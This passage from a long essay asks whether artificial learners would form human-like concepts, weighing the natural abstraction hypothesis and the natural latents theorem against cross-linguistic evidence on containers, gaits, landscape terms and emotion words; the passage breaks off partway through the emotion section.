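# What Universals and Variation in Human Categorization Imply for Convergence among Artificial Learners

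## The claim that different learners will share concepts, and how human evidence bears on it

People everywhere sort things into kinds and name many of them. Trees existed long before anyone sorted them, and any animal that nests, climbs or looks for shade has some reason to tell a tree from a rock. Bottles exist because people make them, and the line between a bottle and a jar may depend as much on how people pour, store and sell things as on anything about glass. Would a learner with different senses, needs and history form either concept? Psychologists, linguists and anthropologists have collected a great deal of evidence about where human groups agree and disagree in their categories, but it bears on this question less directly than one might expect, because humans are all rather similar learners.

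Words, categories, concepts and similarity judgments are different things. A word is a label in a particular language. A category is a set of things that a learner treats alike for some purpose, such as the plants a forester counts in a timber survey. A concept is the internal representation a learner uses to pick out a category and draw inferences about its members. For example, a person who has the concept of a tree expects a trunk to have roots, even without seeing them. A similarity judgment is a person's report of how alike things seem, given when a researcher asks them to sort or rate the things without using names.

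Convergence here means that different learners arrive, without copying, at the same concepts or at concepts that translate into one another. To the extent that a child got her concept of a bottle from learning her parents' word, she has not converged with them, and neither has a language model that learned the word from human text. Concepts are distinct from words. An infant may treat trees alike with no word for them, and speakers of two languages may have different naming patterns, meaning that they group different sets of objects under one word, and still find the same objects alike.

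### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, proposed a bold answer. He started from a practical worry. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly anyone cares about the exact arrangement of atoms that makes these up. Whoever wants to tell a machine what people value therefore needs concepts that the machine and the people share. Wentworth's hypothesis is that the physical world makes such concepts available to almost any learner, and he split it into three claims:

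- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself holds all the information that matters far away from it.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

A gear's angle of rotation is an example of what Wentworth means by a summary. The gear consists of an enormous number of jostling atoms, but anyone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only that angle. He argues that chaos makes such summaries common. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about their positions grow until an observer can no longer tell where in the box any ball is. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box don't change, so these are the only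 things worth remembering for later.

Wentworth treated abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims, and convergence as closer to a mathematical claim, ideally supported by theorems. The claims can fail separately. For example, the world might abstract well while people categorize it in some other way for their own reasons. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a critical review of Wentworth's program, likewise separates the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from his mathematical description of them.

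Human evidence bears most directly on human-compatibility. If people in different places use different sets of summaries, then "the abstractions that people use" are not a single set that the world could match. Human evidence also bears on convergence, because human communities are a sample of learners, though from a very narrow range.

One argument for the hypothesis, quantified in the essay *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, is that people learn words from very few examples. A one-megabyte image contains 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images, and a rule for "does this image contain a dog?" must classify every one. Learning an arbitrary rule of that kind from labeled examples would take something like 2^8,000,000 examples, but people usually work out what someone means by "dog" from between one and five. They must therefore do nearly all the narrowing down before they hear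 the label, by noticing patterns that other people also notice, which leaves few candidates for what the word could mean.

I think this is persuasive about people as far as it goes, but it does not settle why they share the stock of candidates.

People might share the concept of a dog because they look at the same dogs, or because their brains have the same built-in habits of grouping. A commenter on the essay added that by the time a child meets the word "dog", she already knows about objects, animals, heads and legs, so she has only a few differences of size, fur and ears left to learn. That makes learning any one word less surprising, but the earlier concepts still need explaining.

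### Natural latents and the translation theorem

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) provides a theorem for part of the convergence claim. In its setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models cover some observable quantities, which the agents divide in the same way into parts X₁ and X₂. Each model also contains a latent variable, a hidden quantity that the agent uses to explain what it observes. Alice's latent is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ, and the two need not be alike. The theorem addresses when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

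The setup rests on three assumptions. Alice and Bob model the same observables and divide them into the same parts. They make the same predictions, so that each assigns the same probability to every possible combination of X₁ and X₂. And each agent's latent accounts for all the dependence between the parts, a condition called mediation:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]

In words, once an agent knows the value of its latent, learning about one part gives it no further information about the other.

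Alice's latent must also satisfy redundancy, which means she can work out its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at thermal equilibrium. An observer can estimate it very precisely from either of two well-separated chunks of the gas, so it satisfies redundancy. Given the temperature, the detailed motions of the molecules in one chunk provide no information about those in the other, so it also satisfies mediation.

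The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. By redundancy, Alice's latent Λᴬ equals some function f₁(X₁) and also some function f₂(X₂), so the two always agree. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent Λᴮ, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Two independent quantities can only be certain to agree if neither varies. Λᴬ is therefore constant for any given value of Λᴮ, which makes it a function of Λᴮ.

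Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that natural latents are the only latents that carry the guarantee under these assumptions. Bob may choose X₁ itself as his latent, since anyone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. He may equally choose X₂. For the guarantee to cover both choices, Alice must be able to compute her latent from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

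Real cases satisfy the conditions only roughly, and the theorem allows for that. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always give the same majority. Knowing the majority in one batch leaves on average about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a single fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

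The guarantee runs in one direction. Bob's latent may contain much that Alice's lacks, and each determines the other only if both are natural. If Bob memorized the state of every molecule in one chunk of gas, the temperature could be calculated from his latent. But he might never calculate it, and it would be odd to credit him with the concept. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition for why both learners might use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that mediates between the parts, so a predictor with limited bandwidth has a reason to use it. It is also the largest summary that every part contains, which should be useful to a learner who cannot rely on any single observation.

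### Where the assumptions may fail

The theorem assumes common observables, which learners with different sensors may lack. A learner that sees trees and one that only smells them receive different data. The theorem can still apply if Alice and Bob differ about any number of other observables, as long as they share X₁ and X₂. An animal with eyes and a machine with sonar, for example, might both detect where the trunks stand. But that overlap would not help them share a concept that depends on color.

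Requiring identical predictions is strict, because even a small difference between two learners' probability distributions can give them completely different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a communication channel that takes in a million bits and puts out a million. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2^50. Their distributions are only about 50 bits apart by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between distributions, which is tiny compared with a million bits, yet Alice's natural latent is the entire message and Bob's is empty.

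One fair objection is that Alice and Bob hold plainly different theories of the channel, so the measure of distance may be at fault. A commenter doubted that learners with slightly different training data would differ in this peculiar way, and an addition to the post proves a loose bound for one specially constructed latent. Still, near-agreement by that measure does not by itself guarantee shared concepts.

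Dividing the same data into different parts can change whether a natural latent exists. Suppose the parts are three single flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The bias mediates between the flips, but it fails the redundancy condition because it can't be determined from one flip. There is no other natural latent either, because it would have to be computable from the first flip. It could then contain no more than that flip's result, which the other two flips do not reveal. With 1,000 flips in two batches of 500, however, the bias is an approximate natural latent, because either batch gives a good estimate of it.

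*Natural Latents: The Concepts* has a similar example with gas. Two pistons that push against each other settle at the same pressure but may keep different temperatures, so pressure is natural across the pair. If they exchange heat instead, temperature is natural. The essay argues that many reasonable ways of dividing a system usually lead to the same latent. That seems right for a gas but is harder to judge for the contents of a kitchen.

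The theorem does not take a learner's needs into account. Alice and Bob only make predictions, and mediation requires them to account for everything that the two parts have in common. A learner that only wants to know which plants it can eat does not have to do this. It might do very well with a category that includes some trees, some shrubs and a few fungi, and never form a summary of trees in general.

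The essay's treatment of dogs carries over fairly well to "tree". One dog is a poor guide to dogs, since it may have three legs, so the parts have to be large random sets of dogs, each big enough to reveal what dogs are generally like. Drawing those sets seems to require already knowing which animals are dogs. In the essay's account, clustering algorithms handle the same circularity by guessing the members, estimating what they have in common, revising the guess, and repeating until it settles. Usually only a few stable solutions exist.

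A commenter replied that somebody still has to choose the features, and that anyone who knows to look at fur and barking already has the concept. For learners with different sensors, this objection is what matters most in the dispute, because different sensors deliver different features. The defense is that dogs form a cluster whether one compares genomes, faces, fur or barks, so the choice of features hardly matters. That is plausible for dogs and probably for trees, but less clear for bottles. Sorting by material would group a glass bottle with a glass jar, while sorting by use might group it with a carton.

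Bottles raise a further complication because people decide which bottles to make. The essay discusses minivans and pickup trucks, which form two clusters only because manufacturers build few vehicles in between. Manufacturers could change the clusters by filling the gap, but an observer can't change them by looking at the same vehicles differently. So a newcomer might well arrive at the local concept of a bottle by studying local bottles, even though the community's history determined which bottles exist there. A learner in a community with different containers would have no reason to arrive at the same concept.

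### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, argued in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026) that even if many learners end up with the same concept, this would not show that the concept belongs to the structure of the world. He compares this to convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved much the same shape from very different ancestors because they all had to move fast through water without wasting energy. The shape also depends on having a spine. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same sea without one, and they look nothing like sharks. Kulveit likewise expects learners to converge on concepts when they face similar data and pressures, but their agreement may break down when the architecture, training or goal changes.

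Kulveit accepts that a good deal of convergence will occur. All computation uses energy, so every learner has a reason to compress. An apple described atom by atom has about 10^25 degrees of freedom, but for many purposes its position and momentum are enough. He therefore expects even aliens to have concepts of arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. He would also expect concepts of containers, paths and tools if the aliens lived at a human scale and acted in similar surroundings. He would expect concepts of apples, chairs and promises only if they studied the earth or learned from human data.

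Kulveit's main example of fragility is image recognition. An ordinary classifier and a person may agree that a photograph shows an apple, but almost imperceptible changes to the pixels can make the classifier confident that it shows a toaster. Kulveit describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers to give consistent answers for the same image at several resolutions. The changes that fooled these classifiers made sense to people. For example, one turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark contour and using the white of the cloud as snow. Kulveit concludes that human-like visual concepts depend on a constraint in the learner as well as on the pictures. Human evidence calls for similar care, since two groups that agree about ordinary trees may disagree about bamboo, palms and tall shrubs.

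One commenter argued in reply that the natural abstraction hypothesis relies on pressures that nearly all learners face, namely to predict well and to save time and memory. If learners needed to share more than these pressures, the hypothesis would be weaker and less interesting. The commenter expected agents with different senses to converge on many of the same abstractions, though each might also have some of its own.

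The reply is strong, and the shark example partly supports it, because water's drag constrains any body moving through it, including a submarine. But "predict well" leaves out what the learner is trying to predict. Two learners with equally limited memory will discard different details if one has to find nectar and the other has to build a roof. A pressure to compress that all learners face produces shared concepts only where the same summary serves nearly every purpose, as temperature does for a gas. Whether everyday categories are like that is an empirical question, and convergence between neural networks does not settle it. Wentworth and Lorell cite that convergence in support of their view, while EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* reports a 2026 re-examination that found a more complex picture.

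### What agreement and variation among people can show

Kulveit's warning applies to people with special force, since they are about as similarly built and similarly pressured as learners get. When communities across the world turn out to have the same category, at least four explanations are available:

- The world: the things really do fall into these groups, and people notice.
- Shared biology: people have the same kind of eyes, hands and brains, which favor these groups.
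- Shared history: the communities inherited the grouping from common ancestors or borrowed it from one another.
- Shared purposes: people everywhere have to do the same things, such as carry water, and they group things by use.

A category is world-driven if its boundaries follow structure that exists apart from the learner's body, needs and customs. It is learner-driven if they follow the learner's senses, body, needs or built-in biases, and convention-driven if they follow a community's history and customs. Many categories will be mixtures. Only the world-driven part gives a general reason to expect a learner unlike us to agree with us. Shared purposes also give a reason, but only for learners that have those purposes.

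A small calculation shows how little agreement may establish. The numbers are illustrative and come from no study. Suppose a category is either world-driven or a reflection of shared biology alone, and that the two possibilities start out equally likely. If it is world-driven, the chance that all the communities in a survey agree on it is 90%. If it only reflects shared biology, the chance is 80%, since the communities have the same biology. The survey finds agreement. By Bayes' rule the probability that the category is world-driven is now

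0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53

The survey might have taken years, but finding agreement raised the probability only from 50% to 53%, because agreement was likely under both accounts.

Variation changes the odds on the world-driven account more than agreement does in an example that adds a convention-driven account, on which the chance of agreement is, say, 20%. If the three accounts start out equally probable, agreement raises the world-driven account from 33% to 47% and shared biology to 42%. Variation lowers the world-driven account to 9% and shared biology to 18%, and raises convention to 73%. Agreement thus multiplies the odds on the world-driven account by 1.8, while variation divides them by 5. Other numbers would give other results, and the asymmetry would shrink or disappear if variation were common even in world-driven categories.

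People share their senses, their size, most of their needs and nearly all of their evolutionary past. If a category still differs between communities, then these shared features and the structure of the world are together not enough to determine it. A learner that lacks the shared features is even less constrained to form any one version of the category. But agreement between communities does not show that such a learner would form the same category, because the features people share may have produced the agreement.

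Variation between communities counts against the hypothesis only if the communities have encountered the same sorts of things. If people lack a concept of snow because they have never seen it, that is not evidence about how well snow abstracts. Even when this condition is met, variation does not refute every version of the hypothesis. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* compares choosing abstractions to taking books off a shelf that the environment has stocked. On that view, two communities may choose different abstractions, but the hypothesis still rules out a continuum of arbitrary choices. This weaker claim is testable, since members of one community should be able to learn the other's concept from a handful of examples.

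The inference fails if only the labels vary. English speakers say "tree" and Spanish speakers say "árbol", and nobody takes that as evidence about concepts. Even when one language has a single word where another has two, speakers of both may notice, remember and act on the same distinction. If naming patterns would differ 70% of the time for world-driven categories and 70% of the time for all others, a difference in naming does not change the odds that a category is world-driven. When two languages divide bottles from jars in different places, researchers still have to ask speakers to sort the objects without names, or to predict something new about them, before the difference counts against a shared concept.

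## Household containers named in English, Chinese and Spanish

*Knowing versus Naming* (Malt, Sloman, Gennari, Shi and Wang, 1999) compared how speakers of English from the United States, Mandarin Chinese from China and Spanish from Argentina named and sorted 60 ordinary containers from kitchens and bathrooms. An English speaker would call more than half of these objects bottles or jars, and the rest shared some obvious feature with those. In the naming task, participants gave the name they would ordinarily use for each object. In three sorting tasks, they put photographs of the objects into piles by overall similarity, by physical features or by function.

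Speakers of the three languages divided the objects very differently by name. Grouping each object under its most common name, and counting only the main noun so that a baby bottle is a bottle, gives seven categories in English. The largest were jar (19 objects), bottle (16) and container (15). Spanish had fifteen categories. Spanish speakers called 28 of the objects *frasco* and only three *botella*, the dictionary translation of "bottle". Chinese had five categories, and one of them, *ping*, included 40 objects.

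The 16 English bottles fell into seven Spanish categories. Spanish also groups objects that English separates, since *frasco* covers more objects than any English name does and so must include things from at least two English categories. Some of the splitting reflects only how the names are formed. An Argentine who says *mamadera* and an English speaker who says "baby bottle" have noticed the same thing, but the English name contains the word "bottle".

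### Comparing names with piles

To compare the groups without deciding which words translate which, the researchers looked at pairs of objects. Sixty objects make 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs. For each language group, the researchers gave every pair a name-similarity score, which was high if speakers tended to give both objects the same name, and a sorting score, which was high if many people put both objects in the same pile. If, hypothetically, 40 of 50 Argentines put a shampoo bottle with a ketchup bottle and only 5 put it with a jam jar, the first pair would get a much higher sorting score. Each group had a list of 1,770 scores for each task, and the researchers could correlate one group's list with another's. A correlation of 1 means that the two lists rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other.

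The correlations between languages ran from .35 to .55 for names, .55 to .79 for sorting by function, and .91 to .94 for overall sorting. Speakers of the three languages agreed almost completely about which objects were alike, though they disagreed a good deal about what to call them.

The naming correlations with Chinese are low partly because *ping* is so broad. About 48% of all pairs share their most common name in Chinese, against 23% in English and 24% in Spanish. Because each pair is scored only as sharing a name or not, this difference would limit the correlation between English and Chinese to about .58 even if every English category fitted inside a Chinese one. The breadth of *ping* does not explain the low correlation between English and Spanish, whose speakers put almost the same number of pairs under one name but differ over which pairs.

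The naming correlations also depend on the choice of objects. The 60 objects are similar containers with no sharp boundary between bottles and jars, so one would expect their names to vary the most. Adding forks and armchairs would surely have raised the correlations, since speakers of all three languages give forks and jars different names.

Variation within that region was uneven. Malt, Ameel and colleagues (2013), in *Human locomotion in languages*, describe containers as a middle ground between things with sharp natural divisions and things with none, such as colors. Similarity does constrain their names. Objects that clustered together in the overall sorting tended to share a name in each language, while the languages differed more over objects that belonged to no cluster.

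### How names come apart from similarity

Malt, Sloman and their colleagues proposed three mechanisms to explain the gap. One is chaining, in which a name spreads from one object to another that resembles it. The name "bottle" spreads from a glass wine bottle to a plastic shampoo bottle, and then to a squeezable bear full of honey, although the bear looks very little like the wine bottle. What a community calls a new object therefore depends on which similar objects already have names.

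The order in which people encounter objects can produce different categories even where everyone perceives the same similarities. Suppose object B is equally similar to A and C. In one community, A is already common and has a name when B appears, so people extend A's name to B, and C gets a new word later. In another, C comes first, so people extend its name to B. Speakers in both communities would agree that B is equally similar to A and C, but they draw the boundary on opposite sides of it. A newcomer could not tell from the objects alone which came first.

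Convention is simpler. Someone, often a manufacturer, names a thing, and other people use the name so that others will understand them. American English speakers call a small drinks carton with a straw a "juice box", and a speaker who thought it was more like a bottle would still have reason to call it a juice box.

The third mechanism is pre-emption, in which an object's established name keeps another suitable name from spreading to it. Argentines might have called a baby's bottle a *botella*, since it is quite like other bottles, but they already had the word *mamadera* for it.

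Under all three mechanisms, convention drives where the boundaries fall, but the boundaries are not arbitrary. In chaining, for example, a name can spread only from one object to a similar one, so a category's most distant members may have little in common, but a series of similar objects should connect them. This constraint rules out most conceivable sets of categories, though many remain possible.

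The same pattern appears in names for furniture. English speakers distinguish a chair from a sofa by how many people it seats. Chinese speakers call a hard seat *yizi* and an upholstered one *safa*, however many people fit on it. Both distinctions rest on real features that anyone can see, but they group furniture differently, so an upholstered seat for one person is a chair in English and a *safa* in Chinese.

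### Whether only the labels differ

The simplest reading of these results is that everybody has the same concepts of containers and the languages just label them differently. In *Where are the Concepts?*, Malt, Gennari and colleagues consider this and two other possibilities. One is that learning words creates most of a person's basic concepts, in which case English and Spanish speakers would have substantially different sets of basic concepts. The other is that single words are poor guides to concepts, but the pattern of naming across many words and languages still reveals something that speakers share.

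The container results are strong evidence against the idea that words create concepts. Speakers of the three languages agreed far more when sorting the containers by similarity than when naming them. If they had judged similarity by name, they should have agreed about as poorly on both. The chapter cites similar results. Roberson and colleagues compared 17 languages and found that people sorted colors in much the same way despite naming them differently. Saalbach and Imai studied Mandarin classifiers, the words that a speaker must put between a number and a noun, which group nouns into classes. The classifiers had no influence on how Mandarin speakers judged objects in several tasks, but they had a small effect in two others. Language may therefore influence similarity judgments a little.

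Showing that people share the concepts is harder. All three groups of participants lived in industrial societies, where factories make much the same plastic tubs and spray cans, so their agreement might partly reflect long familiarity with similar goods. These data do not show whether people who store food in gourds and baskets would sort the 60 photographs differently.

Ameel, Storms, Malt and Sloman (2005) compared French and Dutch speakers in Belgium, who presumably shopped for much the same things. Differences in naming between these groups are therefore less likely to come from having met different containers. The two groups still named the containers differently, though their similarity judgments agreed closely. People who had grown up with both languages used French and Dutch names that matched each other better than those of people who spoke only one. Everyone named the same containers,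 so this shift in category boundaries must have come from the speakers' experience of language.

Sorting is also a coarse measure. A correlation of .91 over 1,770 pairs can coexist with substantial disagreement, because a large share of the pairs are easy. Nobody is likely to confuse a toothpaste tube with a large jug. Suppose for simplicity that each group either puts a pair together or does not, and that each puts a quarter of the pairs together. Two groups could then disagree about 60 pairs and still correlate at .91. Only 16 × 19 = 304 pairs match an English bottle with an English jar. If all 60 disagreements were among those, the groups would differ substantially about where to draw the line between bottles and jars, and the overall correlation would still be .91.

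People agreed less when they sorted the containers by function than they did in overall sorting. This counts against the idea that people everywhere group containers by shared purposes, since sorting by function should then have produced the most agreement. Perhaps "function" was a vaguer instruction. One person may think of holding liquids and another of washing hair, which would lower the correlation even between groups with identical habits. But people in the three countries may also use containers differently. Either way, the close agreement in overall sorting probably comes more from how the objects look than from how people use them. The main remaining explanations are the structure of the objects and the visual system that humans share, and the study's results cannot distinguish between them.

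Names do not simply reflect concepts. Malt argued in 2013 that what a person calls an object depends on the communicative task. Malt and Sloman (2007) had earlier tested this with stories in which one person made an object for one purpose and another person used it for something else, such as a tea kettle that became a watering can. Readers accepted both names when a character had to talk about the object. Which name they preferred depended on how long the second use had lasted, which use the listener knew about and how much the object looked like other things with each name. It is more plausible that readers were choosing a word the listener would understand than that their concept of the kettle changed with the listener.

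This weakens the case that different names mean different concepts, but it does not show that the concepts are the same. Malt and colleagues grant that, if "concept" means the knowledge that goes with a word, English and Spanish speakers have somewhat different concepts, since "bottle" and *botella* apply to different things and suggest different properties. An Argentine who reliably tells a *frasco* from an *envase* knows something that an English speaker who has never needed that distinction may not. The three groups demonstrably agree on most judgments of similarity, but those judgments alone do not determine the boundaries between categories, so she must know more than which containers are alike.

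### Walking and running

Containers are a hard case for shared boundaries because manufacturers can fill nearly any gap between two kinds, as they can with minivans and pickup trucks. Human gaits, by contrast, have a natural gap between them. A person on a treadmill that slowly speeds up walks faster and faster, then abruptly breaks into a run, with no intermediate gait. In walking, the legs swing like pendulums and at least one foot is always on the ground, while in running, the body lands and rebounds, and both feet are in the air at one point in each stride. Energy use, stride length, stride frequency and the time each foot spends on the ground all have values characteristic of one gait or the other.

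Malt, Gennari, Imai, Ameel, Tsuda and Majid (2008), in *Talking about Walking*, tested whether names follow this break. They filmed a student on a treadmill at various speeds and slopes and asked speakers of English, Dutch, Spanish and Japanese to name what she was doing in each clip. Speakers of all four languages drew a strict line between walking and running, and people's judgments of how similar the clips were showed the same break. There was no sign that speakers divided the clips by speed or apparent effort instead. The languages differed within each gait, where English and Dutch speakers made more distinctions. English, for instance, has "jog" and "sprint" as well as "run".

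In their 2013 follow-up, Malt and colleagues studied gaits beyond those filmed on a treadmill. They started from a list of more than 250 English verbs for ways of moving, kept those for upright gaits with a characteristic movement of the legs, and added several gaits that Japanese and Argentine informants suggested. A student trained in dance acted them out on an outdoor walkway. The researchers dropped those that looked too alike, which left 36 clips, including walks, runs, hops, jumps and skips. Speakers of the same four languages named the gaits, and other participants sorted them by physical similarity.

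The names largely followed the physical similarities that people perceived. The researchers found no case in which speakers of all the languages ignored an obvious physical difference and named the movements on some other basis, such as the mover's goal. Speakers didn't switch to another basis for rare movements such as skipping, either. The languages differed mainly in how many distinctions they made. This disagreement is milder than the one between "bottle" and *frasco*, because a speaker of the language with fewer words can treat the extra ones as subdivisions.

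The study covered only four languages, three of them Indo-European, and most participants were university students. Starting from English verbs may also have favored movements that English speakers find distinct. Most importantly, every participant walks and runs, so they have felt the break between the two as well as seen it, and shared biology might contribute to their agreement. That break is also the only one that physiologists have measured independently of people's judgments. For hopping and skipping, the researchers had no ready biomechanical analysis to compare with the names, so they relied on people's own sense of physical similarity.

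Still, the treadmill result is better evidence for a world-driven boundary than anything in the container study. A wheeled robot with a camera could find the boundary between gaits from how long each foot stays on the ground, and another machine with pressure sensors in the floor could find it from the force of the landings. Several separate measurements each reveal the gait, which is roughly the redundancy that Wentworth and Lorell require of a natural latent. Containers have much less of this redundancy, since knowing that a container is plastic helps little in predicting the width of its mouth.

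### What a learner without language would share

A learner with cameras and many household containers to examine, but no human language, would probably find many of the same similarities among them that people do, if it attended to shape, size and material. That condition matters because the people who agreed so well all relied on human vision. A learner that recognized things by smell might well group an empty vinegar bottle with a pickle jar, and nothing in the sorting results suggests that this would be a mistake.

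There is little reason to expect such a learner to share the boundaries of "bottle", *botella* or *ping*. It might draw a line where the containers in front of it leave a clear gap, as speakers of all three languages tended to do. Elsewhere the line depends on which objects came first, what a manufacturer printed on the label and which words already named other things. This is evidence against the claim that everyday human categories in general are summaries any learner would reach, but it is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that the world offers a limited set of possible categories from which communities choose.

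If that weaker claim is right, an outsider should be able to learn any of these categories from a handful of examples. An English speaker could probably learn *mamadera* from one example, because babies' bottles already stand out from other containers. *Frasco* might be much harder. If she had to learn it nearly object by object, knowing it would be closer to remembering a list.

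## Concepts that share a word: landscape terms and emotions

The container study compared which objects speakers put under one word, but linguists can also compare which concepts share a word. Russian has one word for tree and wood, French has one for wood and forest, and Yaqui, an indigenous language of Mexico and Arizona, has one for tree and forest. Linguists call it colexification when a language uses one word for two concepts that other languages name separately. Tjuka, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications with New Workflows and Data*, explain that the term leaves open how the sharing came about. The word may have two related senses, like German *böse* ("angry" and "evil"), or one broad meaning, like Vietnamese *xanh*, which covers blue and green. The sharing may also be a coincidence of sound, as with the English "ear" of corn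 and the ear on a head.

Colexification is useful evidence because words tend to spread to similar meanings, as "bottle" spread from wine containers to shampoo containers. Accidents of sound rarely give the same two concepts one word in unrelated languages, so a pairing that recurs around the world probably joins concepts that people find related. *Conceptual similarity and communicative need shape colexification* (2021) supports this with experiments in which pairs of participants preferred to give similar meanings the same word when they had no special need to tell particular meanings apart. Changing what they needed to communicate changed which meanings shared a word.

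A Russian speaker can still tell a tree from a plank, so colexification is much better evidence of which concepts people treat as related than of which concepts they have.

### From dictionaries to clusters

Youn, Sutton and colleagues (2015), in *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics*, turned this idea into a measurement. Suppose a researcher looks up "sun" in a dictionary of Lakhota, a language of North and South Dakota, and finds two words. She then checks each word for other meanings. One has none, but the other, *wi*, also means "moon" and "month", so she links "sun" to both. She does the same for Coast Tsimshian, a language of British Columbia and Alaska, where a word for "sun" also means "moon" and "heat". The link between "sun" and "moon" now has a weight of two, because one word in each language has both meanings, and the link between "sun" and "heat" has a weight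 of one.

Other languages add different links. The Japanese dictionary links the sun to divinity and time, while the dictionary of !Xóõ, a language of southern Africa, links it to thirst and daytime. With data from enough languages, the heavy links show pairings that recur across many languages, and the light ones show pairings found in only a few. An algorithm can then look for clusters of meanings that have many links to one another and few to other meanings.

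The researchers applied this procedure to 81 languages, chosen from different branches of the world's language families and from every inhabited region. They took 22 starting meanings, all for things in the sky or the landscape, from the Swadesh list, a standard list of basic vocabulary. They considered these a demanding test because surroundings differ between deserts, coasts and mountains. If surroundings shape how people relate concepts, the effect should appear in landscape words.

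Three clusters emerged. One contains water and things made of it, such as seas, lakes and rivers. A smaller one links stone and mountains. The third is looser, with an earthly part and a heavenly part connected mainly by clouds. It includes wind, sky, fire, and periods of time such as the day and the year.

*Shared structure of fundamental human experience revealed by polysemy network*, by Liang, Xu and Ran (2024), illustrates the local variety around such clusters. Its database covers 60 basic concepts in 61 languages. Words for water commonly also mean rivers, lakes, rain or soup. They can also mean perfume in German, the slope of a roof in Spanish and self-respect in Arabic. The database probably understates this variety because it leaves out meanings that require specific cultural knowledge to understand, such as the Chinese use of "fire" for a health condition.

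### What the two tests could detect

To find out whether the clusters depend on where and how people live, Youn and colleagues divided the languages by region, by climate, by coastal or inland location, and by whether they had a literary tradition. For each group they built a branching tree of the 22 meanings, in which the most closely related meanings join first. They compared trees by taking three meanings at a time, such as sea, salt and sun, and checking which two join first in each tree. The trees for the Americas and Oceania differed on 56% of the 1,540 possible triplets.

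The researchers compared distances like this one with two kinds of simulation. In the first, they shuffled the meanings at random among the tips of the trees. The shuffled trees nearly always differed more than the real ones, so the groups share some structure. In every group, for example, sea and salt were closer to each other than either was to the sun. In the second simulation, the researchers drew groups of the same sizes at random from the 81 languages, ignoring region and climate. These random groups differed about as much as the real ones, so the researchers detected no effect of geography, environment or writing.

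The shared structure is real but modest in this comparison. Any three meanings can join in three ways, so two unrelated trees would agree on about 33% of triplets. The trees for the Americas and Oceania agreed on 44%.

The second result is even easier to over-interpret. If two random groups often differ on around half the triplets, then the trees depend heavily on which languages are in a group. The regional groups had between 15 and 29 languages each, and only 13 languages were classed as coming from arid places. The trees could have revealed a large effect of region or climate, but variation between groups would have hidden a moderate one. The preprint reports "no significant influence from environmental or cultural factors", while in the journal version Youn (2016) and coauthors call the structure "largely independent" of them. Even the second wording is a little strong for this test.

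Studies of single pairs of concepts have found such effects. Regier and colleagues reported in 2016 that languages in warm climates are more likely to use one word for ice and snow. *Foggy connections, cloudy frontiers* (Urban, 2023) examined cloud and fog, which are both tiny water droplets in the air, at different heights above the ground. On a high mountain, clouds form around the observer, so the difference can disappear. In a database of 334 languages and dialects, those spoken at high elevations were more likely to have one word for both. The 22 meanings do not include ice, snow or fog, so the trees could not have shown either pattern.

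Surroundings only partly explain which languages have separate words for cloud and fog. When Urban looked at 78 languages in and around the Central Andes, elevation no longer clearly predicted which ones did. The Quechuan languages use one word for both on the high plateau of Bolivia and also in the lowland forests, which suggests that they inherited the usage. Blum, Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Lexibank 2*, searched word lists from more than 3,100 languages and found a single word for sun and moon in six language families, all in South America. They suggest ancient contact as a possible reason. The search missed Lakhota and Coast Tsimshian, which also use one word for sun and moon, so the pattern must be somewhat more widespread than the results imply, but it still looks more regional than universal.

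The starting list also limits the conclusion, because Youn and colleagues chose meanings that most languages have words for and that are likely to take a single word. Their results therefore show how people relate concepts such as sun, stone and water to other things, not whether people have those concepts. This gives some support to Wentworth's claim that people use the world's own summaries, but it covers the part of the vocabulary where support is easiest to find.

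### Emotion words in 20 language families

Emotions are a harder case because nobody can point at grief as they can at a mountain. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, applied the method to 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages. They used an existing database of word lists, which allowed a far larger sample than reading dictionaries by hand. In Persian, for example, *ænduh* means both grief and regret. In a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, *dard* means both grief and anxiety.

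The researchers built a network of emotion concepts for each of 20 language families and used an algorithm to divide each network into clusters. They compared the clusters of every pair of families with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. The average was 0.09 for emotion concepts and 0.35 for color concepts, which the researchers analyzed in the same way.

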